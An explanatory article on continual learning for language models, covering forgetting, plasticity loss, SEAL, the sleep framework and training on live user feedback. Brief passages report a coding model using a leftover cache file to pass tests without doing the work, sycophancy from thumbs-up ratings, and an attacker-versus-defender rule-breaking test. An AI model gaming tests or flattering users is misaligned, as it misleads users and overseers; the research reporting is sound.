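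The model's average score on 24 benchmarks rose from 73.0 to 78.5. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 79.5. The computing for the final training run cost less than $450,000, but the whole programme cost about $40 million.

The gains are substantial, but the average of 5.5 points overstates them. More than half the benchmarks cover the company's own fields. Without a single test of political neutrality, on which the score rose from 51.5 to 97.3, the average gain would be 3.7 points. The developers also ran the comparison themselves and included none of OpenAI's GPT-6 models.

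In the results from Chen, Parker and colleagues, the coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9, far below Opus 4.8's 57.4. Factual accuracy also fell from 76.2 to 73.7, and robustness from 66.7 to 60.3, although they describe coding as the only domain with mild forgetting. These losses are modest compared with the broad gains, and they suggest that forgetting needn't prevent a developer from improving a very large model after its original training. The model was continually fine-tuned in planned stages on data that engineers had selected, and did not learn from live use.

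### From a few rounds to hundreds

A model updated weekly goes through 52 rounds of training in a year, and one updated daily goes through 365. The experiments on forgetting involve far fewer rounds. Joshi and colleagues trained on two tasks in succession, and Marek and colleagues' toy model learned four.

Small losses could add up over a longer sequence. If each round removed 0.5% of a model's remaining performance on some old skill, the model would retain 97.5% of its original performance after five rounds but only 22% after 300. A test with 97 questions couldn't reliably detect the loss from one round, because half a percent of 97 is less than one question. Chen, Parker and colleagues note that large models now tend to forget in this way, slowly and in amounts that are hard to measure.

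The losses might not accumulate so regularly, because later training could restore access to facts that earlier training had hidden, as it did in Palit and colleagues' experiment. A short test can also mislead, because one that ended during that experiment's collapse would have overestimated the lasting damage, and one that ended at the recovery would have missed the slow decline that followed.

The remedies may also weaken with repetition. In Marek and colleagues' four-task experiment, a copy of the current model generated the replay material before each new task. If this were repeated over hundreds of rounds, a skill that had faded by round 40 would be poorly represented in the replay material for round 41. A developer could generate the material from the original checkpoint instead, but that checkpoint would lack the skills added since. Even if reinforcement learning keeps each new model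 close to the previous one, hundreds of small changes can still add up to a large difference from the original.

### When a model gets worse at learning

A model can keep its old skills and still become less able to acquire new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity. Detecting it takes long experiments. For *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, for up to 48 cycles. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, then discarded the copy.

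Training on other languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model started to learn it less efficiently. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters. The decline was fairly small. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity without abrupt changes of language, when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages.

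The researchers fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

T is the number of rounds of 5 billion tokens, and P is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent tokens. Doubling the model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula gives 360 rounds, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This fits an earlier finding by Springer and colleagues that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining.

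Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that size delays the problem but can't prevent it. The delay could be very long, however. For a model with a trillion parameters, the same formula puts the point of decline at about 540 trillion tokens, though this estimate is uncertain because that model would be over 3,000 times larger than any they trained. The problem is more concerning for small models trained on tens of thousands of tokens per parameter, since the formula would place many of them well past the point of decline before release.

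Nobody has identified a single cause of plasticity loss, the decline in a model's ability to learn from new data. As training continued, many units in some models became almost inactive, including more than 95% of those in one layer of a 53-million-parameter model. But a 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity without a similar increase in inactive units. Proposed remedies include limiting the growth of the weights and periodically resetting inactive units. However, a unit that is inactive on one kind of text may be needed for another, so resetting it could cause forgetting.

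## Moving new knowledge into lasting weights

Replay, careful settings and training on a model's own answers all limit what a model forgets when a developer teaches it something new. The developer still has to decide what the model should train on and which weights should hold the result. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to work out how to make both choices so that a fact a model reads in one session is still in its weights months later. Researchers call this consolidation, which means moving information from short-lived storage, such as the context, into lasting weights.

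### Writing better training material

Training a model on a sentence is a poor way to teach it a fact. Suppose the company with the payment-testing rule fine-tunes its assistant on the sentence "Payment tests use the shared database." Training makes that sequence of words more likely, but the assistant may still use a mock when asked to write a test, because the sentence doesn't mention mocks. A person studying the rule would rephrase it and work out what follows from it.

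Zweiger, Pari and colleagues got language models to do something similar with a method called SEAL, described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). The model generates training data from what it is given and then learns from that data, according to MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*. For the payment rule, it might write "A payment test with a mock breaks company policy" and "The company banned mocks after one hid a serious bug." The software then fine-tunes the model on these sentences.

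SEAL uses reinforcement learning to teach the model which texts are worth writing. The model writes several versions of the material for a passage. A program trains a separate copy of the model on each version, then asks each copy questions about the passage without showing it the passage. The reward for a version is:

r = 1 if its copy answers better than before, and 0 otherwise

If two of five copies improve, training makes the model more likely to write texts like the two that helped. As in test-time training, an inner loop updates the weights and an outer loop makes those updates more useful. Someone has to supply the questions while the model learns to write these texts.

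The rewriting made a large difference in tests reported in *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), which used SEAL as a baseline for its own method. On questions from SQuAD, a collection based on Wikipedia passages, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 31.9% correctly without seeing the passages. Fine-tuning it on a passage raised this only to 33.4%, while SEAL's material raised it to 46.7%. On a small set of ARC puzzles, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded 72.5% of the time with SEAL, compared with 10% when it trained on generated data without first learning how to write it.

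But SEAL does little to protect what the model already knows. Each update can overwrite earlier ones, and Behrouz and colleagues cite the SEAL paper on the risk that repeated rounds will cause catastrophic forgetting. Each candidate text also needs its own fine-tuning run, which limits how many candidates the model can try.

### Changing only a few memory slots

An ordinary feed-forward layer uses all its weights on every token, so an update to it can affect almost anything the model does. A memory layer instead has a large table of slots, each with a key and a value, and for each token the model reads only the few slots whose keys match best. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and her colleagues teach a model new facts by updating only the slots it reads heavily for those facts and rarely for other text.

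To find those slots, the program gives each one a score:

score = (share of the new text's lookups) × log[(N + 1)/(n + 1)]

N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary pretraining text, and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. The formula gives more weight to rarely used slots, as keyword search does to rare words. Suppose N is 1,000. A slot that gets 40% of the new text's lookups but appears in 999 of the batches scores 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004. It probably stores something general, such as grammar. A slot that gets 10% of the lookups but appears in only nine batches scores 0.1 × 4.6 = 0.46, so training changes that one.

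After a model with 1.3 billion parameters learned a set of new facts through full fine-tuning, its score on Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge, fell by 89%. With LoRA, the score fell by 71%. Updating only the selected slots lowered it by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

This is a large improvement, although 11% is still a lot to lose if it happens regularly. If the model lost 11% of its remaining score each time it learned one of ten such sets of facts, it would end up with 31% of its original score. The method also requires a model with memory layers, which most models don't have. It probably suits separate facts better than skills. Learning to edit a podcast, for example, might require changes to the slots that the method avoids.

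### Blocks that update at different speeds

Nested Learning, which Google researchers presented in November 2025, updates some weights more often than others. Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning* compares current models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new ones. A model has only its context and what it learned in pretraining.

The researchers' Hope architecture fills this gap with a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different intervals. (It also contains a memory module based on Titans.) Each block has a chunk length C, and its weights θ follow this rule:

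θ_(i+1) = θ_i − Σ η_t ∇L(θ_t; x_t) if i is a multiple of C

θ_(i+1) = θ_i otherwise

The sum covers the tokens since the block's last update. The block's weights therefore stay fixed for C tokens, and then the block takes one ordinary training step on all of those tokens.

Suppose the gradients on four successive tokens are 3, 1, −3 and −1, and the learning rate is 0.1. A block with C = 2 moves down by 0.4 and then back up, while a block with C = 4 doesn't move. If all four gradients are 1, both blocks end up 0.4 lower. Slow blocks thus filter out short-lived fluctuations and store what stays the same over a long stretch of text. They also change less often, which protects their contents.

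According to The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting*, one version of Hope has four levels, with chunk lengths from 16 to 16 million tokens. In a 160,000-token session, the fastest block would update 10,000 times, while the slowest would update only once every 100 such sessions.

The largest Hope model in these tests had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. It averaged about 58% on common benchmarks, compared with about 57% for Titans and 52% for a transformer. The Decoder calls the margin small. These benchmarks measure general ability, so they don't show whether Hope can keep what it learns over time.

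Under this update rule, each chunk length divides the next one, so whenever the slowest block updates, all the faster blocks update too. Behrouz and colleagues acknowledge that catastrophic forgetting can happen at these moments. Gabe Goodhart of IBM, quoted in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, also thought the results didn't solve forgetting, though they suggested that spreading updates over several time scales could reduce it.

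### Moving memories during sleep

Google's sleep framework builds on Hope and tries to save a block's contents before an update overwrites them. A version of the paper has been public since September 2025, and the current version appeared in June 2026. Turing Post's *Continual Learning Is Back, and It’s About to Put Models to Sleep* points out that a separate paper from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Maryland, *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, came out eight days before Google's. Most people didn't hear of Google's method until October 27, when the company published the blog post *The sleep framework*.

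While awake, the model takes in text and its fast blocks change. During sleep it receives little or no new text and goes through two stages, which the researchers call memory consolidation and dreaming.

Consolidation uses a mixture of experts, in which a layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token. For example, a fast block might update every 1,000 tokens and a slow block every 10,000. When the fast block is due for an update, the program calculates its new weights but, before applying them, sets up two versions of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher is the current model. The student is a copy that has the fast block's new weights, lacks that block's temporary experts, and has one extra low-rank expert in the slow block. Training adjusts only this extra expert until the student responds like the teacher.

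The new expert thus learns to make up for what the fast block is about to lose. The program then applies the update, clears the fast block's temporary experts for reuse, and keeps the new expert in the slow block. After ten rounds, the slow block is due for an update, and the program moves its contents to an even slower block in the same way.

All the other weights stay frozen while the new expert trains, so this stage doesn't overwrite old knowledge directly. The new expert could still interfere with old skills when the router selects it, just as an adapter can.

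Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, normally trains a small model to copy a large one. Here the student has more parameters than its teacher, so the researchers call the process knowledge seeding. No outside text arrives during sleep, so the teacher generates the material. The student writes its own continuations, and the program measures how far the student's probabilities for each token are from the teacher's.

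Matching the teacher's probabilities wasn't enough, because the student still reproduced the teacher's behaviour only weakly. The researchers therefore added a reward for continuing a text as the teacher had:

r = γ · r_meaning + (1 − γ) · r_wording

The first part is 1 if a separate, frozen model judges that the two continuations mean the same, and 0 if it doesn't. The second depends on how many words or word pieces would have to change to turn one continuation into the other:

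r_wording = 1 − (changes needed)/(length of the longer text)

If too many changes are needed, r_wording is 0. Suppose the teacher wrote "payment tests use the shared database" and the student wrote "payment tests need the shared database". One word in six differs, so r_wording is about 0.83. With γ = 0.5, the whole reward is (1 + 0.83)/2, or about 0.92. A further setting, α, balances this reward against the penalty for differing from the teacher's probabilities:

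objective = (1 − α) · reward − α · divergence

### Rehearsing on generated text

The dreaming stage extends SEAL. The model reads some material and writes texts based on it, while each router also picks one expert at random. This brings in unrelated knowledge, which the researchers hope will lead the model to connections it would otherwise miss. The program scores each text by the gradient it produces, keeps the highest-scoring texts and adds a few at random for variety. As in SEAL, it then fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each text and rewards the texts whose copies improve.

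The selection step lets the model try more texts than was practical in SEAL. In the ARC experiment, the model wrote 60 texts for each puzzle, and the program discarded 45 of them before the compute-intensive fine-tuning.

Behrouz and colleagues cite work in which self-distillation, or training a model on its own output, reduced performance on unfamiliar problems by up to 40%. They also cite reports of training that collapsed after many repetitions. They argue that sleep should be safer because the model stores new knowledge in fresh parameters before rehearsing. This is plausible, but testing it would take a long series of sleep cycles.

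### Two languages in sequence

The first group of experiments tests learning in sequence. One of them, taken from the Nested Learning paper, uses two languages that were not in the model's pretraining data: Manchu, a nearly extinct language of northeastern China, and Kalamang, which fewer than 200 people speak in Indonesian New Guinea. The model is given material on each language and then translates sentences into English. It is tested either right after learning one language or after learning both in sequence.

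After learning a single language, every version of Hope did at least as well as ordinary in-context learning. After learning both, the model that relied on in-context learning got much worse and translated largely as if it had never studied them. Hope retained more of what it had learned, especially as stages of consolidation were added. With three stages, it scored nearly as well as it had on each language alone. These scores appear only in a plot, without exact values. The model trained with supervised fine-tuning forgot at least one of the languages and did worse on it than in-context learning.

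This is good evidence that the updates preserve something that would otherwise be lost. However, a sequence of two languages is very short. The comparison also left out an obvious baseline, a frozen model whose software saves the materials for both languages and loads the right set for each sentence.

In a second sequential test, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters learned to classify short texts while new categories kept arriving. One of the three datasets has 77 kinds of messages to a bank, such as card problems and PIN resets, and another has 150 kinds of requests to a digital assistant. Hope with sleep was the most accurate method on all three, ahead of elastic weight consolidation and Hope without the distillation step.

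### Ten million tokens

The second group tests memory for long texts. The BABILong benchmark hides facts in large amounts of irrelevant text, and a model must find and combine them. Hope with sleep did about as well as Titans up to roughly a million tokens. Beyond that, Titans got much worse, but Hope still scored almost perfectly at 10 million tokens, the equivalent of more than a hundred novels. GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, both now old models, failed beyond 128,000 to 256,000 tokens.

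Hope and the other small models had trained on the benchmark's kind of task before being tested, while the GPT models had not. Without that training, all the small models, including Hope, did much worse. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to retain a particular kind of fact over a very long text, but not that it would retain the right things from six months of varied work.

The researchers also varied the update schedule on shorter texts, including fictional patient records and scientific papers. Performance improved with more stages of consolidation and fell when the slowest block updated more often. This fits the idea behind Hope that some memories should be hard to change.

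### Facts from documents

The third group repeats SEAL's test on SQuAD passages. The table gives the percentage of questions that the model answered correctly without the passage in its context.

| Training | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the passage alone | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, with four memory levels | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

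Sleep beat SEAL by 2.2 points with one passage and by 3 points, or about 29 of the 974 questions, with 200. With one passage, the version without dreaming scored 3.8 points above the untrained model, and dreaming added another 13.2. For learning facts from documents, the quality of the training text seems to have mattered more than the new parameters that make the framework unusual.

The model trained on all 200 passages in a single run rather than one after another, with five generated texts for each. The test therefore shows that one update can store many facts, but not whether the model would retain the first passage after 199 later updates.

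### Mathematics and puzzles

The fourth group tests reasoning. The researchers trained two Qwen models, with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and tested them on three sets of competition problems. Each score is the average over 16 attempts. For the larger model, the percentages were:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.8 | 68.1 | 42.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.5 | 66.4 | 43.7 |
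| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 76.4 | 68.1 | 44.9 |
| Self-distillation | 76.6 | 67.4 | 45.1 |
| Sleep | 79.2 | 69.0 | 46.1 |

In the self-distillation method, a model that has seen a worked solution teaches a copy of itself that hasn't. Sleep scored highest on all three tests with both the larger and the smaller model. But each AIME test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, more than sleep's lead over the next best method on either test. Adding new parameters raised the larger model's average by about 1.1 points. None of these tests measured what the models had forgotten.

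Each training step took about four times as long as a step of supervised fine-tuning, but according to the paper, supervised fine-tuning would need 3.6 to 4.8 times as much time to reach the same scores. This figure is relative and comes from small models, so it is of little use for estimating how much compute a frontier model would need for a nightly sleep phase.

On the ARC puzzles, the success rate was 80% with sleep, compared with 72.5% for SEAL. The test used only eight puzzles, from a set that excluded unsolvable ones, and the model made five attempts at each. It therefore succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts with sleep and 29 with SEAL.

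### What the model decides for itself

After Google's post appeared, many people online took it to mean that the company had built a model that makes itself smarter. The researchers had encouraged this reading somewhat with their subtitle, *Learning to Self-Modify and Consolidate Memories*, and with an abstract that describes recursive self-improvement "without human supervision".

People still control most of the learning process, contrary to this reading. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports Google's statement that the method works within a fixed architecture and under training rules set by people. The researchers decide how often each block updates, how many parameters the model can unlock and how to reward its generated texts. Even the "new" parameters can be in the model from the start, unused until they are unlocked.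 The model mainly contributes by writing the text it trains on. In Dupoux and colleagues' terms, people still do most of the work of System M, which decides when and what to learn.

Search Engine Journal also notes that the framework is research, not a product. Google hasn't announced a plan to use it in Gemini, and the facts in the experiments came from documents rather than conversations with users. The publication speculates that if Google did use it, a model might, for example, change its answer about a company after rehearsing on generated text, without any new information about the company. It presents this as an inference from the design, and the experiments didn't test for it. The worry is reasonable because random experts are meant to mix knowledge from different fields.

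### Writing the numbers directly

All these methods change weights by training. In November 2026, Takehi and his collaborators reported that GPT-6 Astra had repaired a small language model by editing its weights directly, without training. They also reported that Astra had worked out from a network's weights that the network was trained to play the video game Pong, and had written the weights for a model that could play Go.

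Hindustan Times compares ordinary training to natural selection and Astra's edits to genetic engineering. The edits are impressive, but like the repair, they aren't continual learning, because Astra changed other models' weights and not its own. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who wasn't involved, thought Astra could probably do this only because it had trained on accounts of people doing similar experiments. If the skill improved, a model might one day write a fact into its successor's weights without any training examples. It would still need to avoid damaging everything else stored there, which is the problem the methods above are meant to solve.

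### From small experiments to a frontier model

The largest models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters. Thomson Reuters' work on a far larger model suggests that size alone needn't prevent a developer from updating the weights, but nobody has publicly shown that SEAL, sparse memory fine-tuning or the sleep framework works near that scale. Larger models might make better use of these methods because they write better training material, but they also have more knowledge and skills to lose, so testers would have more to check.

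The short sequences are a more serious limitation. Reading 10 million tokens may have involved many consolidations, but all were for one kind of task. A convincing experiment would give a model different documents every night for several months, then test it on the first week's facts and on skills that none of the documents covered.

New parameters could also accumulate. The framework can clear the experts in a fast block once their contents have moved to a slower one, but the slowest block has no slower block to receive its contents. In a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, a low-rank expert with an inner dimension of 64 has 2 × 4,096 × 64 parameters, or about 524,000. Adding one expert to each of 32 layers every night would add 6.1 billion parameters in a year, more than three-quarters of the size of an 8-billion-parameter model. The router would use only a few experts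 for each token, so computing time might not grow much, but the provider would have to store them all. The experiments added only five small blocks. A developer could merge or delete old experts, but this could cause the forgetting they were meant to prevent.

Most of these results come from the people who invented the methods. Search Engine Journal found no outside replication of the sleep framework. Hope and the sleep framework also build on Titans, whose results an independent team had trouble reproducing. SEAL has had somewhat more outside scrutiny, because Google's researchers used it as a baseline. It greatly outperformed plain fine-tuning in their tests too. Its central finding, that a model learns much more from a fact when it first writes about that fact in several ways, is therefore probably the safest to build on. A developer could already use it to prepare the training data for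 its next frozen model.

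## Learning from live use

SEAL and the sleep framework trained models on documents that researchers had selected, but deployment records are unsorted. A day's records from a coding assistant contain good and bad answers, many of which nobody commented on, and a developer must tell the good from the bad before training on them. The developer can use ratings, test results, what the user did with the output or the user's next message. Each of these measures something slightly different from the quality of the answer, and training can make that difference matter a great deal because it pushes the model towards whatever the developer measures.

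### What each signal measures

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons measure whether users liked an answer when they read it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because people tend to like answers that agree with them and may not find out for months that the advice was bad. Ratings also come only from users who choose to give them.

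What users do with an output is a far more plentiful signal. When a programmer presses Tab to accept a suggested line of code, it shows that the line looked useful at that moment. GitHub designed the original version of its coding assistant, Copilot, to achieve the highest possible acceptance rate, but *The road to better completions* explains that this can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. A model could score well by offering little more than closing brackets. GitHub therefore began to count the characters that programmers accept and then keep.

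A user's edits can be more informative than acceptance. If a programmer replaces a mock with the shared database, the change shows what the assistant should have written. But programmers also delete correct code, for example when a feature is cancelled. Rejections can be ambiguous too. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source training loop that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds, even if the user only stopped to answer the phone.

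Test results don't depend on anyone's mood, but they measure only what the tests check. A payment test that uses a mock runs quickly and passes, so this signal would reward what the company forbids. Models also find ways to pass tests without doing the work. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes practice tasks in which its coding model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what the deleted function had looked like.

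A user's written reply can explain what was wrong with the model's answer, even if the user never rates it. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers with a whole sentence, and the user writes, "I said YES or NO only."

Most conversations contain little clear feedback on the model's answers. *WildReward* (2026) used a language model to classify the follow-up messages in 10,000 samples from real chats. Only 1% were positive, and about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. A developer can't treat the lack of a complaint as approval, because users may leave after getting a good answer or after giving up.

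Researchers therefore have to filter heavily. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained a model on real chats, but only from users who had enough history and gave meaningful feedback. For mathematics, it used simulated users because no open dataset contained real conversations about complex reasoning. Real users also make mistakes, which a model would learn if it trained on every correction.

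### Comparing several attempts

Once a developer has a signal, an update rule has to turn it into changes to the weights. Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program gives each answer a reward r. The rule then calculates each answer's advantage, which is how much better it did than the rest of the group:

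Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose an assistant writes four versions of a function, and only one passes its tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The successful version has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.7, and the others each have an advantage of about −0.6. Training makes every token in the successful version more likely and every token in the others less likely. Earlier methods estimated the expected reward with a second model, often as large as the first. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead.

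A single lucky answer shouldn't change the model too much, so GRPO limits each update. For each token, it calculates the ratio ρ between the token's new probability and its probability when the model wrote the answer. The objective for that token is:

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A]

The clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, training gains nothing more from a successful token once its probability has risen by 20%. A KL penalty also discourages the model from moving far from a reference version.

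When all four versions fail, every reward equals the mean, so GRPO gives each version an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them. GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If one wrong line breaks a 200-line function, training discourages the other 199 lines too.

The need for a group of answers to the same question is a more basic obstacle in live use. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question. A programmer won't review 64 versions of a function, and a bank's agent can't make the same transfer 64 times to see which attempt works. A developer could recreate the situation in a simulator, but the model would no longer be learning directly from live use.

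### Learning from hindsight

With self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a model can learn from a single attempt if it gets feedback from a person or another source. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the fact that a model can often recognize its mistake once the feedback is in its context. The same model first answers without the feedback, as the student, and then judges that answer with the feedback in its context, as the teacher.

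Suppose the assistant writes a payment test with a mock, and the programmer replies that payment tests use the shared database. The program adds this reply to the teacher's context. It doesn't ask the teacher for a new test. It goes through the original test token by token and compares the probabilities that teacher and student give to each possible next token:

advantage = log(teacher's probability/student's probability)

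When the assistant chose a database, the student might have given "mock" a probability of 0.9 and "shared" 0.05. The teacher, with the reply in its context, might give them 0.1 and 0.8. The advantage is then log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, for "mock" and log(0.8/0.05), or about 2.8, for "shared". In parts of the test that the reply doesn't affect, the two models' probabilities nearly match, so the advantages are close to zero.

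Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing the KL divergence between them. The program holds the teacher's probabilities fixed during the update, because otherwise training could close the gap by making the teacher ignore the feedback. The assistant should then be more likely to choose the shared database without a reminder. Unlike a reward, the programmer's reply can teach the assistant an option it never tried. But if the programmer was wrong, SDPO would teach the assistant that mistake.

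Hübotter and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 131 programming-contest problems, with error messages and failed tests as feedback. SDPO raised accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. It matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many answers. Average accuracy on tests of other skills fell from 43.5% to 42.4% with SDPO and to 41.8% with GRPO.

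The model was trained and scored on the same problems, and training used a random half of the scoring tests. The scores therefore measure progress on problems that the model had practised. On science and tool-use questions, where the researchers held out separate questions for scoring, SDPO's lead was smaller, at 70.2% against 66.6%.

SDPO also gave the teacher a successful solution from another attempt at the same problem, when there was one. A live system would often lack such a solution. In a shorter comparison, accuracy was 48.3% with both solutions and program output as feedback, and 39.9% with program output alone. A user's reply can contain a correction that an error message doesn't, so accuracy in live use might fall between the two.

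The method depends on the model's ability to learn in context. SDPO did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but its advantage grew with model size. The teacher also has to change slowly. When it changed as fast as the student, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Averaging the teacher's weights over many updates raised the peak to 49.3%.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* applies the same comparison to users' replies. After the complaint about yes or no, for example, the teacher gives lower probabilities to the words that followed "YES". Cursor used a similar method to train Composer 2.5. When the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, the training program inserted a hint listing the available tools at that point and updated the model on that one turn. Cursor's use of the method shows that a developer finds it useful for a commercial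 model, but Cursor wrote the hints itself, so this doesn't show that users' replies would work as well.

### Turning game records into lessons

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, March 2026) adds a step between collecting the records and updating the weights. The system has the model write down general lessons from the records, then trains it to follow those lessons without having them in its context. The developer needs only the records and doesn't have to score them or have access to the user's computer.

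The model reads a few dozen records one at a time, adding one or two lessons to a list after each. The program repeats this to produce ten different lists. It gives one list to a frozen copy of the model, which acts as the teacher. The student starts partway through a recorded session and writes the next response without the list, and training brings its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The developer deploys the updated model, collects new records and starts again.

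The researchers at Microsoft tested the system on two text games. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a 3-by-3 grid with two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target. The researchers removed the rules from the instructions, so the model had to discover them from messages about events such as hitting a wall or falling into a hole. Each round of training used 1,280 or 6,400 games.

On Frozen Lake, a model with 1.7 billion parameters initially solved 7.3% of new maps. After training on its own lessons, it solved 31.1%, somewhat more than with the lessons only in its context. With lessons from a larger model instead, it solved only 22.7%. Among the bank agents, by contrast, Mistral Large gained more from the stronger model's notes than from its own. Bank rules are mostly facts that any model can use, whereas Dong and colleagues suggest that a small model may be unable to carry out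 a larger model's strategy.

Training on written lessons worked much better than training on raw records. On Sokoban, another model solved 7.5% of maps before training, 7.8% after training on raw records and 21.4% after training on lessons. This agrees with SEAL's finding that a model learns more from material it has first rewritten. Success rates also rose over successive rounds, and the model's ability to follow unrelated instructions stayed close to its original level.

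However, this is weak evidence about deployment. No users were involved, the experiment ran for only a few rounds, and the games always gave immediate, accurate feedback. A person who read 1,280 games on a 3-by-3 grid would presumably solve nearly all the new maps, so the model was learning slowly even with unusually good feedback.

### One attempt at each task

CLaaS, short for continual learning as a service, is closer to a working service (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, *CLaaS*, June 2026 preprint). The model gets one attempt at each scenario, as it would with a real customer. While one processor answers requests, another trains an adapter on recent attempts. The system loads each new version of the adapter into the running model without interrupting service.

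The system keeps each attempt for a while and trains on it repeatedly. This replay of recent attempts is mainly meant to get more learning out of each one. Training starts when 32 examples are available. The system discards attempts older than a set limit because they no longer resemble what the model would do now.

Fallah and colleagues tested CLaaS on a contest between two models. The defender, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, received a set of rules to follow. An attacker had up to three chances to make it break one, and changed its approach after each failure. A program checked the defender's answers. The researchers divided 100 scenarios into five groups of 20 and tested the defender on all 100 after each group. The table shows how often the defender followed the rules, averaged over nine runs.

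| Method | Groups not yet seen | All groups at the end | Loss on earlier groups, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2% | – |
| Earlier feedback in context | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++, a reward-only rule | 37.0% | 43.9% | 8.3 |
| PPO, which also trains a model to predict rewards | 37.6% | 49.0% | 5.4 |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 |

GRPO isn't in the table because it needs several attempts at each scenario. SDPO's 61.2% on unseen groups is more useful than its final test score, since the final test included scenarios that the defender had trained on. SDPO reached 75.2% when the system could reuse attempts for up to 50 updates, but only 45.3% when it discarded them after one. REINFORCE++ improved as this limit rose to 25 updates, then collapsed at 50.

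Learning this much from 100 scenarios is impressive, but the feedback was again unusually good. Whenever the defender failed, the SDPO teacher received text explaining that the user's message was an attack and that the system's instructions had absolute priority. This feedback included sound general advice as well as a verdict, which may account for some of SDPO's lead over rules that used only pass or fail results. The researchers didn't test how the trained defender responded to ordinary customers. Repeated training to treat user messages as attacks might make a model refuse reasonable requests.

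The algorithm also has no step that tests an update before it goes live. Fallah and colleagues report that too high a learning rate made the model collapse within one or two groups. They could restart their experiment with a lower rate, but in a live service, customers would already have been talking to the collapsed model.

### Retraining Cursor's models on real users

Cursor has gone further in training on real users than any other publicly known effort. Its autocomplete model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). Each time a programmer types or moves the cursor, the model either suggests a change or shows nothing.

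In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, then:

expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion is therefore worth making only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether the model could jump to other places in the code.

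Cursor's update rule works properly only on suggestions from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to send the new version to users and collect fresh data. In September 2025, this took one and a half to two hours per step.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300. The new model would make 790, and users would accept about 303. Programmers would get about as much useful help with fewer interruptions. This is an improvement, but the model seems to have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion, which is a narrower skill than writing better code.

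In March 2026 Cursor reported using the same approach for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts the users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and releases it to users if it hasn't become significantly worse.

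Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the improved version, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response delay fell by 10.3%. These gains come from real users, but they are modest, and Cursor measured them itself without publishing margins of error or the number of updates involved. Composer's updates are online weight updates in a deployed product, although each checkpoint stays frozen until the next one replaces it.

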